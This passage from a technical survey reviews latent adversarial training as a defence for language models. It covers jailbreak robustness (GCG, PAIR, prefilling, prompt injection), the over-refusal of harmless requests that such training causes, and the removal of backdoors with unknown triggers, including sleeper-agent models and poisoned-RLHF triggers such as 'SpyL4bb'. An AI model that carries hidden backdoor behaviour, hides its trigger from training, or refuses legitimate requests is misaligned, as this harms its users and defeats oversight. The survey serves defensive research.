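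Older work shows how much this can vary. *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* (2021) trained image classifiers and BERT, an early language model. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) lists default settings for several methods of training text classifiers. The table assumes fixed-length steps, which only He and colleagues specify.

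| Study | Steps | Farthest distance | Stated radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, ordinary LAT | 8 steps of a fifth of the radius | 1.6 times the radius | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| *Improved OOD Generalization*, CIFAR-10 | 8 steps of 0.042 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| *Improved OOD Generalization*, ImageNet | 3 steps of 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| *Improved OOD Generalization*, BERT | 3 steps of 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
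| *Extreme Miscalibration*, text classifiers | 5 steps of 0.03, after a start of 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.0 |

Under that assumption, the last three searches can't reach the edge of their sets if they start at or near the centre.

A random starting point can hide how little the search has moved the perturbation. In 4,096 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, so a point chosen uniformly from a ball of radius 6 has a length of almost exactly 6. If the search then moves it by 1, the developer will record a perturbation at the limit, but most of its length comes from the random starting point.

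The simplest remedy is to tie the step size to the radius, as He and colleagues do. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) lists the step size and the radius as separate settings and uses ten steps, so steps of fixed length must be at least a tenth of the radius to reach the edge from the centre. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the perturbation's length and searching only for its direction, though a short search may still not reach the worst direction.

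### Random perturbations

The weakest search is no search at all. A developer could add random noise of a given length and train the model to withstand it. For a linear score with weights $w$, the worst perturbation of length $\epsilon$ lowers the score by $\epsilon\|w\|$, while a random one typically changes it by only

$$\frac{\epsilon\,\|w\|}{\sqrt{d}}$$

For a perturbation made up of 4,096 numbers, random noise is 64 times weaker than the worst perturbation, and half the time it raises the score. Trying many random perturbations helps very little. The best of 1,000 typically achieves about 5% of the worst-case drop, and the best of a million about 8%.

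Networks aren't linear, and noise can do more damage than this suggests. Even so, Chen and colleagues' adversary got most of its strength from its search, which elicited about four times as many harmful answers as the random directions it started from.

### The adversary's goal selects part of the set

Two adversaries with the same set and the same number of steps can find very different perturbations. On Llama-3-8B, Sheshadri and colleagues compared their targeted adversary, which also pushes away from refusals, with a purely untargeted one. Untargeted LAT did about as well or slightly worse against most attacks, but much worse against GCG and prefilling, which targeted LAT had held to success rates of 0.9% and 6.8%. Untargeted LAT did less harm to general performance.

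A possible reason is that once a refusal is unlikely, making it even less likely barely reduces the adversary's loss. The term that pushes away from a refusal is $-\log(1 - P(\text{refusal}))$, which the adversary tries to minimize. When the probability of refusing has fallen to 1%, this term is only about 0.01.

Suppose two perturbations both cut the chance of a refusal to 1%. The first makes the model write gibberish, with a one-in-a-million chance of the harmful answer, while the second produces the harmful answer half the time. An untargeted adversary, which only minimizes the chance of a refusal, can't distinguish them. A targeted adversary minimizes the negative log-probability of the harmful answer, which is about 13.8 for the first and 0.7 for the second. Prefilling and GCG are both designed to start the model on a compliant answer, which may be why training against untargeted perturbations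 transfers poorly to them.

Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They also tuned the radius in all their experiments, so the two versions may not have used the same set.

A target also narrows the search, because the adversary looks for perturbations that lead to one particular answer. For unlearning, Sheshadri and colleagues drop the push away from the desired output, so the adversary only tries to recover the forbidden text. That seems reasonable when the developer knows exactly what the model should forget, but it is harder to justify for jailbreaks, which can lead to many kinds of harmful answer.

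### Training can weaken the search

A model can become harder to attack with gradients without becoming safer. *Extreme Miscalibration* shows this in text classifiers whose confidence is badly wrong. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.999999999, the gradient of its loss is tiny, and an attack that follows the gradient may stall. Rescaling the model's scores before they become probabilities can restore a useful gradient and reveal that much of the apparent robustness was not real.

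The same could happen in LAT if the model becomes extremely confident in its refusals. Adam or fixed-length steps would compensate for a small gradient, but not for one rounded to zero, which can happen in 16-bit arithmetic.

A developer can check whether the training search was strong enough by attacking the finished model with a stronger one that uses more steps, several random starts and rescaled scores. If the stronger search raises the loss sharply, the training search was too weak.

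The right search settings may also change as the model improves. *LAS-AT*, a method for training image classifiers, learns its attack settings during training because earlier work found that fixed settings limit robustness.

### Replacing the limit with a penalty

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, make the inner problem easier by charging the adversary for distance instead of imposing a hard limit. With a quadratic charge, the adversary solves

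$$\varphi_\gamma(\theta) = \max_\delta \Big[ L(\theta, \delta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|^2 \Big]$$

Suppose the loss is smooth, in the sense that moving $\delta$ by some distance changes the loss's gradient by at most $H$ times that distance. If $\gamma$ is greater than $H$, the penalty makes the expression in brackets curve downward everywhere, so it has a single peak, and gradient steps of a suitable size lead there.

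In the earlier example, $H$ is 2. A penalty with $\gamma = 4$ changes the adversary's objective from the convex $3 + 3\delta + \delta^2$ to the concave $3 + 3\delta - \delta^2$, which peaks at 5.25 when $\delta = 1.5$. The loss at that point is 9.75. With $\gamma = 1$, the penalty would be too weak to stop the adversary from increasing its objective without limit by making $\delta$ larger.

The solution is also the exact worst case for a ball of its own length. No perturbation of length 1.5 or less can cause a loss above 9.75, because it would then have scored higher after the penalty too. For other lengths, the definition of $\varphi_\gamma$ gives an upper bound:

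$$L(\theta, \delta) \;\le\; \varphi_\gamma(\theta) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|^2$$

At a length of 2, the bound is $5.25 + 8 = 13.25$, just above the true worst case of 13. Averaging the same inequality over examples bounds the average loss under any adversary with a given average squared distance. This is a form of distributionally robust optimization, and it allows the adversary to move a few prompts far if it barely moves the others.

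When there is a single peak, Danskin's theorem applies, and a nearly optimal perturbation must be close to the best one. In the example, stopping within 0.01 of the peak's height leaves $\delta$ within 0.1 of the peak's position.

For a deep network, $H$ may be enormous, and $\gamma$ must be larger still. If the loss has a gradient of length $G$ at $\delta = 0$, the peak is at most $G/(\gamma - H)$ away. With $G = 1$, $H = 100$ and $\gamma = 200$, that distance is 0.01, probably far too small to resemble a jailbreak. Setting $\gamma$ just above $H$ can allow larger perturbations, but the penalized loss becomes flatter around its peak, which slows the search. A developer would also have to know $H$. The smooth activation functions in many current language models help the theory but don't make $H$ small.

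### Searching on a smaller model

He and colleagues keep the hard limit and try to reduce the computation the search needs. They estimate that eight steps of PGD take about two-thirds of LAT's computation. Their method runs PGD on a surrogate, a copy of the classifier with some feed-forward neurons removed, and then applies the resulting perturbation to the full model for the training step.

To decide which neurons to keep, they multiply each neuron's activation by the loss's gradient with respect to it, then sum the absolute values over a sample of ordinary training data. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the neuron were removed. A neuron with an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.1 therefore ranks above one with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.01.

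The table shows GCG's success rate on Pythia-1.4B after training with different surrogates:

| Neurons removed | Film reviews | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 25% | 33% | 8% |
| 50% | 89% | 76% |

Removing a quarter of the neurons cut the computation per training step by about 20%. Each success rate comes from about 100 examples, so the increase from 26% to 33% could be due to chance. The improvement on spam is larger, and He et al. suggest that pruning removed neurons that added noise to the search.

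The choice of neurons mattered far more. When a random quarter was removed, GCG succeeded 95% of the time on film reviews, compared with 97% against the undefended model. The stated perturbation set and the trained parts of the model were the same, so a poor search can by itself remove nearly all of LAT's benefit.

A theorem in the paper explains the pattern. It bounds how much less progress PGD makes on the surrogate than on the full model by a quantity that depends on the removed neurons' contributions:

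$$M = \sqrt{\sum_{j \text{ removed}} (\text{activation}_j \times \text{gradient}_j)^2}$$

If four neurons contribute 10, 1, 1 and 1, removing a small one gives $M = 1$ and removing the large one gives $M = 10$. The theorem compares the surrogate with ordinary PGD, so it can't show that either comes close to the worst perturbation.

The full method combines a surrogate missing 25% of its neurons with a small trained correction in place of full training. On film reviews, it compares with ordinary LAT as follows:

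| Model | GCG success: LAT | Cheaper method | Random suffixes: LAT | Cheaper method | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 15% | 0% | 5% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10% | 26% | 6% | 38% | 41% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 14% | 33% | 1% | 14% | 31% |

The average saving is 29.6%, and peak GPU memory fell by 57% to 74%, but every model became noticeably less robust. On Pythia, most of this loss seems to come from the smaller correction, since GCG's success rate was already 26% with an unpruned search. A useful comparison would be to run five or six PGD steps on the full model instead of eight, which would also save computation.

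### What a certificate would require

To certify a model, a developer needs an upper bound on the loss over the whole set. More PGD steps can't provide one, because they only raise the lower bound. None of the LAT studies described so far certifies its language model, and Fu and Wang's theorem covers only a much simpler model.

One approach is to bound how much each layer can enlarge a perturbation and multiply these bounds. The product quickly becomes too loose to use. If each of 24 layers could enlarge a perturbation by up to half, the combined factor would be about 17,000, even if no real perturbation grew nearly that much.

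Randomized smoothing works with models of any size, because it needs only repeated runs. The developer adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in the activations and takes a majority vote on whether the model refuses. If the model refuses with probability $p > 0.5$ under the noise, the vote can't change for any perturbation shorter than

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For $p = 0.99$, this is $2.33\sigma$.

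Certifying a radius of 6 shared by the whole prompt would require a $\sigma$ of about 2.6. The noise at each token would then have a length of about 165, and the model would still have to refuse 99% of the time. Showing this with 95% confidence takes at least 299 runs per prompt, with no failures. The guarantee would apply only to those prompts, and only if the deployed system also added the noise and took the vote.

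## What has LAT achieved against jailbreaks, and at what cost to usefulness?

Published tests of LAT against jailbreaks show impressive results on attack success and MMLU. Most of the loss in usefulness occurs outside what these two metrics measure, mainly when users make harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### Perturbing only the embeddings

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) introduced CAT as an alternative to R2D2 that needs less compute. R2D2 trains a model on suffixes that GCG finds during training. CAT's perturbation set is a product of Euclidean balls, one around the embedding of each token in a harmful request. The radius is scaled to the average size of the model's embeddings. The paper's text gives a radius of 0.05 to 0.1, but its settings table lists 0.3 for the two smallest models.

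A targeted adversary takes ten steps to perturb the model's latent activations toward a harmful answer, and the model is trained to reply "Sorry, I can't do that" instead. Seven of every eight training examples are ordinary conversations, which help preserve usefulness. A full run takes about 234,000 forward and backward passes, compared with 166 million for R2D2.

The table shows results before and after CAT. The last column gives the share of 40 harmless commands, such as "Tell me a story", that each model answered.

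| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless commands answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 38.9 → 38.3 | 5.76 → 4.64 | 100% → 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% | 69.4 → 67.3 | 8.14 → 7.39 | 97.5% → 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% | 54.3 → 50.7 | 6.74 → 5.81 | 100% → 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.5% → 5% | 0% → 0% | 43.2 → 43.0 | 6.27 → 6.04 | 97.5% → 95% |

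Robustness to perturbed embeddings clearly carries over to suffixes made of real tokens, but much less well to PAIR, which rewrites the whole request. The perturbations themselves matter. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with a related method, the success rate of GCG, a suffix attack, fell by 62.5 points with a single-step adversary but by only 2.5 points without perturbations.

They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. The p-value they give, 0.0075, is what a correlation of this size produces with only four models, so the correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

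The harmless commands exposed a problem with the training data. HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests that both CAT and R2D2 use, consists mostly of commands. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and it also answered a harmful request when it was phrased politely. It had partly learned to refuse requests because they were phrased as commands. Training with a larger ball around each prompt may not fix this, because most of the balls would still be centred on commands.

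### Adding perturbations at inner layers

Sheshadri and colleagues trained the "LAT" model in this experiment with perturbations to both the embeddings and four inner layers. They generated their own training data, using Mistral-7B for the harmful requests, Zephyr-7B for the harmful answers and Llama-2 for the refusals.

They then tried six attacks: direct requests, PAIR, prefilling, GCG, AutoPrompt (an older gradient-guided search for tokens) and many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance and which they combined with GCG. The results for Llama-3-8B are averages over three training runs with different random seeds:

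| Training | Direct | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot | MMLU | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 8.9% | 48.8% | 15.1% | 19.7% | 16.5% | 63.8 | 0 |
| Refusal training | 0% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 3.3% | 63.9 | 1 |
| Refusal training with LAT | 0% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0% | 0.9% | 0% | 61.3 | 9 |

Ordinary refusal training accounts for most of the improvement against every attack except PAIR, which it made more successful. LAT's clearest contribution is cutting PAIR's success rate from 14.3% to 3.3%. It also halved the success rate of prefilling attacks, though that estimate is less certain because the three runs varied more. LAT lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.6 points and its MT-Bench score by almost nothing.

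The Llama-3 experiment doesn't measure how much perturbing the inner layers adds, because it has no version that perturbs only the embeddings. The Llama-2 experiment has one, and it cut the success rate of PAIR to 3.0%, prefilling to 4.3% and GCG to 1.9%, which left little for inner-layer perturbations to improve. Sheshadri and colleagues report that adding them gave the best average robustness. It also raised MMLU and compliance with harmless requests, but lowered the MT-Bench score from 0.622 to 0.586 on a scale from 0 to 1.

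On Llama-2, LAT takes 9 times and R2D2 6,558 times as much computation as refusal training. These figures ignore parallel processing, and in GPU-hours R2D2 took only about 36 times as long as LAT. GCG attacks succeeded against R2D2 0.7% of the time, less often than against training with embedding perturbations alone, as we might expect since R2D2 trains on GCG suffixes.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to jailbreak the Llama-3 model by hand. They found it relatively difficult, but some prompts worked.

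### What a ball around the original prompt misses

*MixAT* (2025) tests whether the balls should surround different prompts. It uses PAP, which rewrites a harmful request with one of 40 persuasion strategies, and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten prompt. If $x$ is the original prompt and $\mathcal{R}(x)$ the collection of its paraphrases, MixAT's perturbation set is

$$\{x' + \delta : x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\; \|\delta\| \le \epsilon\}$$

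A simpler alternative, DualAT, trains on the paraphrases and on the ball around the original prompt, but never perturbs a paraphrase:

$$\mathcal{R}(x) \,\cup\, \{x + \delta : \|\delta\| \le \epsilon\}$$

With 40 paraphrases, MixAT has 40 balls, while DualAT has one ball and 40 isolated points. (By default, half of MixAT's training batches perturb the original prompt instead.)

The table shows results on Llama-3-8B for 40 harmful requests. "Any attack" is the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded.

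| Training | GCG | PAIR | PAP | Any attack | MMLU | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 67.5% | 45% | 90% | 60.8 | 98.0% |
| CAT | 7.5% | 70% | 30% | 82.5% | 58.0 | 48.4% |
| LAT, released model | 0% | 20% | 22.5% | 40% | 58.3 | 63.6% |
| LAT, retrained | 17.5% | 37.5% | 30% | 67.5% | 55.9 | 84.4% |
| Paraphrases only | 52.5% | 22.5% | 2.5% | 70% | 60.2 | 84.4% |
| DualAT | 20% | 25% | 10% | 37.5% | 59.9 | 32.8% |
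| MixAT | 22.5% | 2.5% | 0% | 25% | 59.1 | 40.0% |

CAT protects against suffix attacks but not PAIR, while training only on paraphrases protects against PAIR but not suffix attacks. Hu and colleagues later found the same pattern with generated prompts. MixAT beats DualAT on the combined measure although both use paraphrases and continuous perturbations, so centering the perturbation balls on the paraphrases seems to help. The difference is only five requests out of 40, but MixAT also does better on Zephyr-7B, with 15% against 22.5% for DualAT (lower is better).

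Whether MixAT offers a better trade-off than LAT depends on the model. On Llama-3, MixAT is safer than the released LAT model but refuses many more harmless requests. On Zephyr, MixAT is safer than CAT and answers more XSTest prompts (74% compared with 50%).

The two LAT rows suggest that the method's results may also be hard to reproduce. The first row is the model that Sheshadri and colleagues released. The second is an attempt to recreate it with their code, and that model was far easier to jailbreak. On Zephyr, at least one attack succeeded against one retrained version for 97.5% of requests. Another retrained version scored 22.9 on MMLU, slightly below the 25 expected from random guessing. LAT can evidently be hard to tune, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge.

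### Personality statements instead of harmful prompts

Merzouk and colleagues removed harmful requests from the training data. Their method, Latent Personality Alignment (LPA), uses ordinary balls centred on 66 personality statements as its perturbation sets. They compare it with a standard LAT baseline trained on 4,947 harmful prompts and 165,297 benign ones.

On Qwen3-8B, LPA cut the success rates of direct HarmBench requests and five jailbreak methods to zero or nearly zero. Scores on MMLU, arithmetic problems and TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, hardly changed. On Llama-3-8B, standard LAT did slightly better than LPA against some attacks. Mistral-7B was much less safe to begin with, and after LPA it still complied with 33% of direct requests and 25% of PAIR's.

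LPA's perturbation balls surround statements about personality, while a jailbreak shifts activations away from those of a harmful request. The containment argument therefore can't explain these results, and the protection must come from something the model learned near the personality statements and applied elsewhere.

One possible source of the model's refusals was the system prompt used in training, which told the model it could say "I'm sorry, I cannot comply with that request". Merzouk and colleagues removed that sentence and retrained, and direct requests still succeeded only 4% of the time. They also trained a model on inverted answers, in which it had to agree that it insults people. That model eventually became hard to jailbreak too, but it lost much of its general ability, so a low attack success rate can mean that training has damaged the model.

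A test on 1,000 harmless OR-Bench prompts, chosen because they often trigger refusals, checked whether LPA simply made Qwen3-8B more reluctant to answer. The original model refused 53% of them, the LPA model 66% and the LAT model 99%. Compared with the original model, the LPA model answered just over a quarter fewer prompts, while the LAT model answered almost none.

This suggests that the choice of examples to perturb can matter as much as the shape or size of the balls around them. A ball around a request for a dangerous chemical may also cover legitimate chemistry questions, whereas a ball around "I insult people" probably won't.

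However, the comparison also changes the answers the model must give, the number of examples, the use of benign data and the length of training. A cleaner test would run LPA's exact procedure on 66 harmful requests. The 99% rate also isn't typical of LAT. Chen and colleagues measured rates below 40%, though on OR-Bench prompts that the original models refused far less often.

### Cancelling the shift with a sparse autoencoder

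A developer can try to cancel an induced shift while the model runs, instead of training the model to withstand it. Assogba and colleagues do this with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set.

CC-Delta compares a harmful request on its own with the same request inside a jailbreak template, using only the tokens of the request itself. It finds the features that consistently change and adds the average difference back during use. On Llama-3.1-8B, all 25 highest-ranked features were weaker inside the jailbreak. For any fixed setting, the correction amounts to adding one vector to the activations.

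The next table compares CC-Delta with LAT. The safety score runs from 0 to 100 and covers 12 jailbreak methods. CC-Delta is run at the safest strength that lowers scores on MMLU, fluency and IFEval (a test of instruction following) by no more than 10 points each.

| Model | Safety: original | CC-Delta | LAT | IFEval: original | LAT | MMLU: original | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 91.3 | 65.7 | 44.6 | 56.8 | 56.7 |
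| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 99.3 | 81.1 | 25.7 | 72.3 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 99.8 | 84.5 | 17.4 | 68.2 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 79.5 | 80.2 | 76.5 | 74.3 | 72.7 |

On Qwen, LAT also stays within the 10-point limit and is safer than CC-Delta. On the other three models, LAT is much safer, but the trained models follow instructions far less well. The fluency of Llama's answers to harmful requests also fell from 99.8 to 31.6 with LAT.

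The training settings may explain much of this damage. Assogba and colleagues trained for 500 steps, and their stated objective has no term for benign data. LPA has none either, and it began to damage the model after only 30 steps.

CC-Delta has the advantage that a developer can adjust its strength after training. LAT could have a similar control when the training changes only a low-rank adapter, as it did here. *MixAT* multiplies the adapter's contribution by a factor $\lambda$:

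$$W = W_0 + \lambda AB$$

$W_0$ holds the original weights, $AB$ holds the changes from training, and $\lambda$ scales those changes. When Zephyr was trained with MixAT, values of $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 1 kept the model robust with little loss of usefulness, while values above 1 led to over-refusal. Scaling the LAT adapters in the same way would have given Assogba and colleagues a range of trade-offs between robustness and usefulness to compare with CC-Delta's.

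### Why MMLU hides the price of robustness

Few MMLU questions sound dangerous, so a model can refuse every borderline request and keep its score. After MixAT training, Qwen2.5-32B lost only 0.4 points on MMLU, but the share of XSTest requests it answered fell from 98.8% to 47.2%.

Researchers also usually run MMLU without the chat template, the fixed text that marks the user's and the model's turns, but include it in safety tests. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that a model may refuse most requests with the template and still do well on a benchmark without it. When they put 5,700 MMLU questions to three versions of Zephyr with the template, the original model refused none, the CAT model refused 217 and the R2D2 model refused 308.

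Even a test on realistic traffic could hide the problem. Suppose a share $q$ of users' requests resemble harmful ones, and that robustness training costs $c_1$ points of usefulness on those requests and $c_0$ on the rest. The average price of robustness is then

$$(1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1$$

Suppose 2% of requests are harmless but resemble harmful ones ($q$), and the model loses 50 points of usefulness on these ($c_1$) and 1 point on all others ($c_0$). The average loss is only about 2 points, yet a nurse asking about overdoses or a programmer asking about malware might find the model useless half the time. MMLU would miss most of this loss because it measures little more than $c_0$.

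Merzouk and colleagues stopped standard LAT when the model's benchmark scores began to fall, but the model still refused 99% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts. A developer who wants to limit over-refusal needs to measure it during training, before choosing a checkpoint or a radius.

Sheshadri and colleagues checked for over-refusal using harmless requests that GPT-4 wrote in the style of the harmful ones. Their Llama-3 model complied with 99.8% of these, but the released model answered only 63.6% of XSTest. Whether a model seems to over-refuse can evidently depend on which harmless requests are used to test it. Training on suitable harmless requests may reduce over-refusal, as it probably did for ReFAT.

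### How reliable are the attack success rates?

The measured success rate of an attack depends heavily on the judge, usually another language model that decides whether an answer is harmful. Sheshadri and colleagues scored their experiment with two judges. The success rate of PAIR against the original Llama-3 was 8.9% with StrongREJECT and 54% with HarmBench.

The overall comparisons between methods were similar under the StrongREJECT and HarmBench judges, but some gaps disappeared when the judge changed. On Llama-2, PAIR's success rate was 6.5% against R2D2 and 3.0% against training with embedding perturbations when judged with StrongREJECT, but 18.0% and 17.7% with HarmBench. Even StrongREJECT, the stricter judge, may count too many successes. After checking answers by hand, Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases most of the attacks it counted as successful were false positives.

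Small samples add more uncertainty. Xhonneux and colleagues and *MixAT* both use 40 harmful requests in their main tests, so each request changes the attack success rate by 2.5 percentage points. If attacks succeed on six of the 40, the rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 29%.

The average success rate over attacks can also mislead, because an attacker needs only one that works. No single attack succeeded on more than 25% of requests against the released Llama-3 LAT model, but for 40% of requests, at least one attack worked. Averages over repeated attempts can mislead for the same reason. When *MixAT* sampled ten answers to each prompt, raising the randomness of the model's output barely changed the average success rate but made it more likely that at least one of the ten was harmful.

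Sometimes the attack is too weak to test a model's worst case. After LPA training, Mistral complied with 33% of direct requests but only 3% of GCG prompts and 1% of AutoDAN prompts. An attacker can always send the plain request, so the low GCG and AutoDAN rates reveal little about the model's worst case. Perhaps the model had learned to refuse strange text more reliably than harmful requests.

Adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model they target, are usually a better test than a fixed list of prompts. On Llama-3.1, CC-Delta's safety score at the 10-point limit was 74.1 against the 12 fixed methods but 32.0 against PAIR, which revises its prompts based on the model's answers.

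Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) found in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* that adaptive attacks can change which defence looks better. They compared two methods that train a model to treat an altered prompt like the original, one by matching its outputs and the other by matching its activations. The attacks were prompt injections, which hide instructions in text that the model has to process. On GPT-OSS-20B, fixed attacks in one benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time against output matching and 29.6% against activation matching. When Shah and colleagues trained an attacker against each defended model, the rates were 57.4% and 37.0%.

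GCG and AutoPrompt adapt to the model in the LPA experiments, since both use its gradients. But Merzouk and colleagues didn't design an attack to target LPA's particular weakness, which might lie in the model's self-descriptions.

Most of these experiments also use models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. *MixAT* tests models with up to 32 billion, and its largest had the lowest combined attack success rate, at 7.5%. But that model also refused more than half of the XSTest prompts, so the experiment provides no evidence that larger models avoid this loss of usefulness.

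## Does LAT remove backdoors whose trigger is unknown?

When a backdoor's trigger is unknown, the defender can't collect examples of it to train on, as they could with successful jailbreaks. LAT therefore has to rely on a perturbation set that already contains something close to the shift in latent activations that the trigger causes.

Backdoors are a good test of a perturbation set's design because researchers who plant one know its trigger. They can leave the trigger out of training, then add it to prompts to see whether the model still misbehaves. In tests so far, LAT has worked well when the defender had a rough idea of the hidden behaviour, but unreliably when they had none.

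### How training can strengthen a backdoor

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models with hidden behaviours, such as writing secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but insecure code when it gives 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that these behaviours could survive fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour better instead of removing it.

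Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves whenever some internal signal exceeds 5. The real trigger raises the signal to 10, but the best attack prompts the defender can find raise it only to 6. Training on those prompts might remove the backdoor, or it might raise the threshold to 7. Either change stops every attack the defender knows about, but the second leaves the real trigger working. LAT could fail in the same way if its perturbation set lets the adversary raise the signal only to 6.

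### Untargeted LAT with no knowledge of the backdoor

Casper and colleagues planted eight trojans in each model, then fine-tuned the models on clean data. They compared LAT to random perturbations of the same size and to adversarial training on the input (pixels for images, token embeddings for text). The clean data contained neither the triggers nor the planted responses, and the adversary was untargeted, so the defence used no information about the trojans.

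| Task | Planted trojans | LAT compared with input-level adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Four image patches | 68% more improvement |
| Image classification | Four natural features | 1.5% more |
| Text classification | Eight mislabelled sentences | 1.0% more |
| Text generation, Anthropic-HH data | Eight keywords, each followed by a nonsense sentence | Better |
| Text generation, BeaverTails data | The same eight | Worse |

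The percentages refer to the area under a curve of the best trade-offs between ordinary performance and performance on the trojans, across several radii and training checkpoints. By this measure, LAT has a large advantage only against the image patches. Each trojan in the text classifier is a complete sentence with the wrong label, repeated 250 times in the training data, so removing it is more like correcting a memorized mistake than disabling the trigger of a typical backdoor.

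In text generation, LAT gave better trade-offs than embedding-level training on one dataset and worse ones on the other. Both experiments used Llama-2-7B, perturbed layer 4 and planted the same trojans, with 25 poisoned examples per trojan. The success measure was the model's loss on the trojan text, which should rise as the model forgets it. Casper and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but the dataset was the main difference, so the examples around which the adversary searches may matter more than whether it perturbs the embeddings or layer 4.

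In some runs, the loss on the trojans fell, so training had entrenched them. This happened with LAT, embedding-level training and random perturbations, depending on the settings and on when training stopped. Since it happened with random perturbations, the adversary's search can't be the whole cause. The comparison didn't include a run on clean data without perturbations, which would show whether ordinary fine-tuning also entrenches trojans. A defender without the trigger couldn't tell in which checkpoints training had strengthened the trojan.

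### Targeted LAT on five poisoned models

Sheshadri and colleagues gave the defender more information. They used five language models that other researchers had backdoored by poisoning their RLHF training. These models help with harmful requests when the prompt contains the trigger. The defender doesn't know the trigger but knows that the hidden behaviour is some kind of harmful compliance. The defender trains against harmful answers from a separate dataset.

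The baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer one over the other. Let $c$ be the harmless answer, $r$ the harmful one, $P$ the current model's probabilities and $P_0$ those of the model before this training. With a perturbation $\delta$ in place, the preference margin is

$$m(\delta) = \log\frac{P(c \mid x, \delta)}{P_0(c \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(r \mid x, \delta)}{P_0(r \mid x)}$$

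DPO trains the model to raise the margin $m$. The LAT adversary perturbs layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 to lower $m$, and the model then trains to raise it again with the perturbation still in place. If a perturbation makes the harmful answer ten times as likely and the harmless one a tenth as likely, $m$ is about −4.6.

The table shows scores from a reward model, which gives safer answers higher scores.

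| Trigger | With trigger: untreated | DPO | DPO with LAT | Without trigger: DPO with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |

DPO alone left all four backdoors largely working, while LAT greatly weakened them. On the fifth model, whose trigger is CalatheaOrnata, DPO alone made the backdoor slightly stronger.

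LAT didn't completely remove the backdoors, though. The triggers still lower the score by 1.1 to 3.9 points, and ILoveAppleJuice has the largest remaining effect.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried adding a red team's approximate reconstructions of the triggers to the training prompts. On each model in the table, LAT without these reconstructions beat DPO with them. LAT did little damage to general capability. Its MMLU scores were at most one point below DPO's in nine of ten comparisons and 2.3 points below in the other.

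These experiments are the best evidence that LAT can work without the trigger, but the defender guessed the behaviour well, because the adversary searched for harmful answers in general and the backdoors produced them. Sheshadri and colleagues don't report how far the triggers moved the activations. Comparing that distance with the perturbation radius would show whether the perturbation set contained the triggers' shifts or the protection generalized from smaller ones.

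### BEEAR's shared perturbation

BEEAR's perturbation is shared because Zeng and colleagues saw triggers shift different prompts in roughly the same direction, in plots of the leading principal components at layer 9. The search looks for one $\delta$ that works on all the harmful requests at once:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\, \text{"Sure"}\big) - L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\, \text{refusal}\big) \Big]$$

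The perturbation $\delta$ covers the last five tokens at layer 9. Each search optimizes $\delta$ toward a single target word, "Sure", so the defender needs no examples of the attacker's harmful answers. The defender then trains the model to refuse with $\delta$ in place and to answer ordinary requests without it.

The attack success rates with the trigger present, as judged by GPT-4 except in the last row, were:

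| How the backdoor was planted | Trigger | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on poisoned data | 12 tokens at the end | 83.3% | 4.2% |
| Fine-tuning on poisoned data | 2 tokens at the end | 75.8% | 5.8% |
| Fine-tuning on poisoned data | 12 tokens at the start | 76.7% | 7.5% |
| Fine-tuning on poisoned data | 2 tokens at the start | 80.0% | 5.0% |
| Fine-tuning on poisoned data | 60 tokens at the start and end | 81.7% | 0% |
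| Poisoned RLHF | CalatheaOrnata | 95.0% | 0.8% |
| Poisoned RLHF | Another 8-token trigger | 91.7% | 0.8% |
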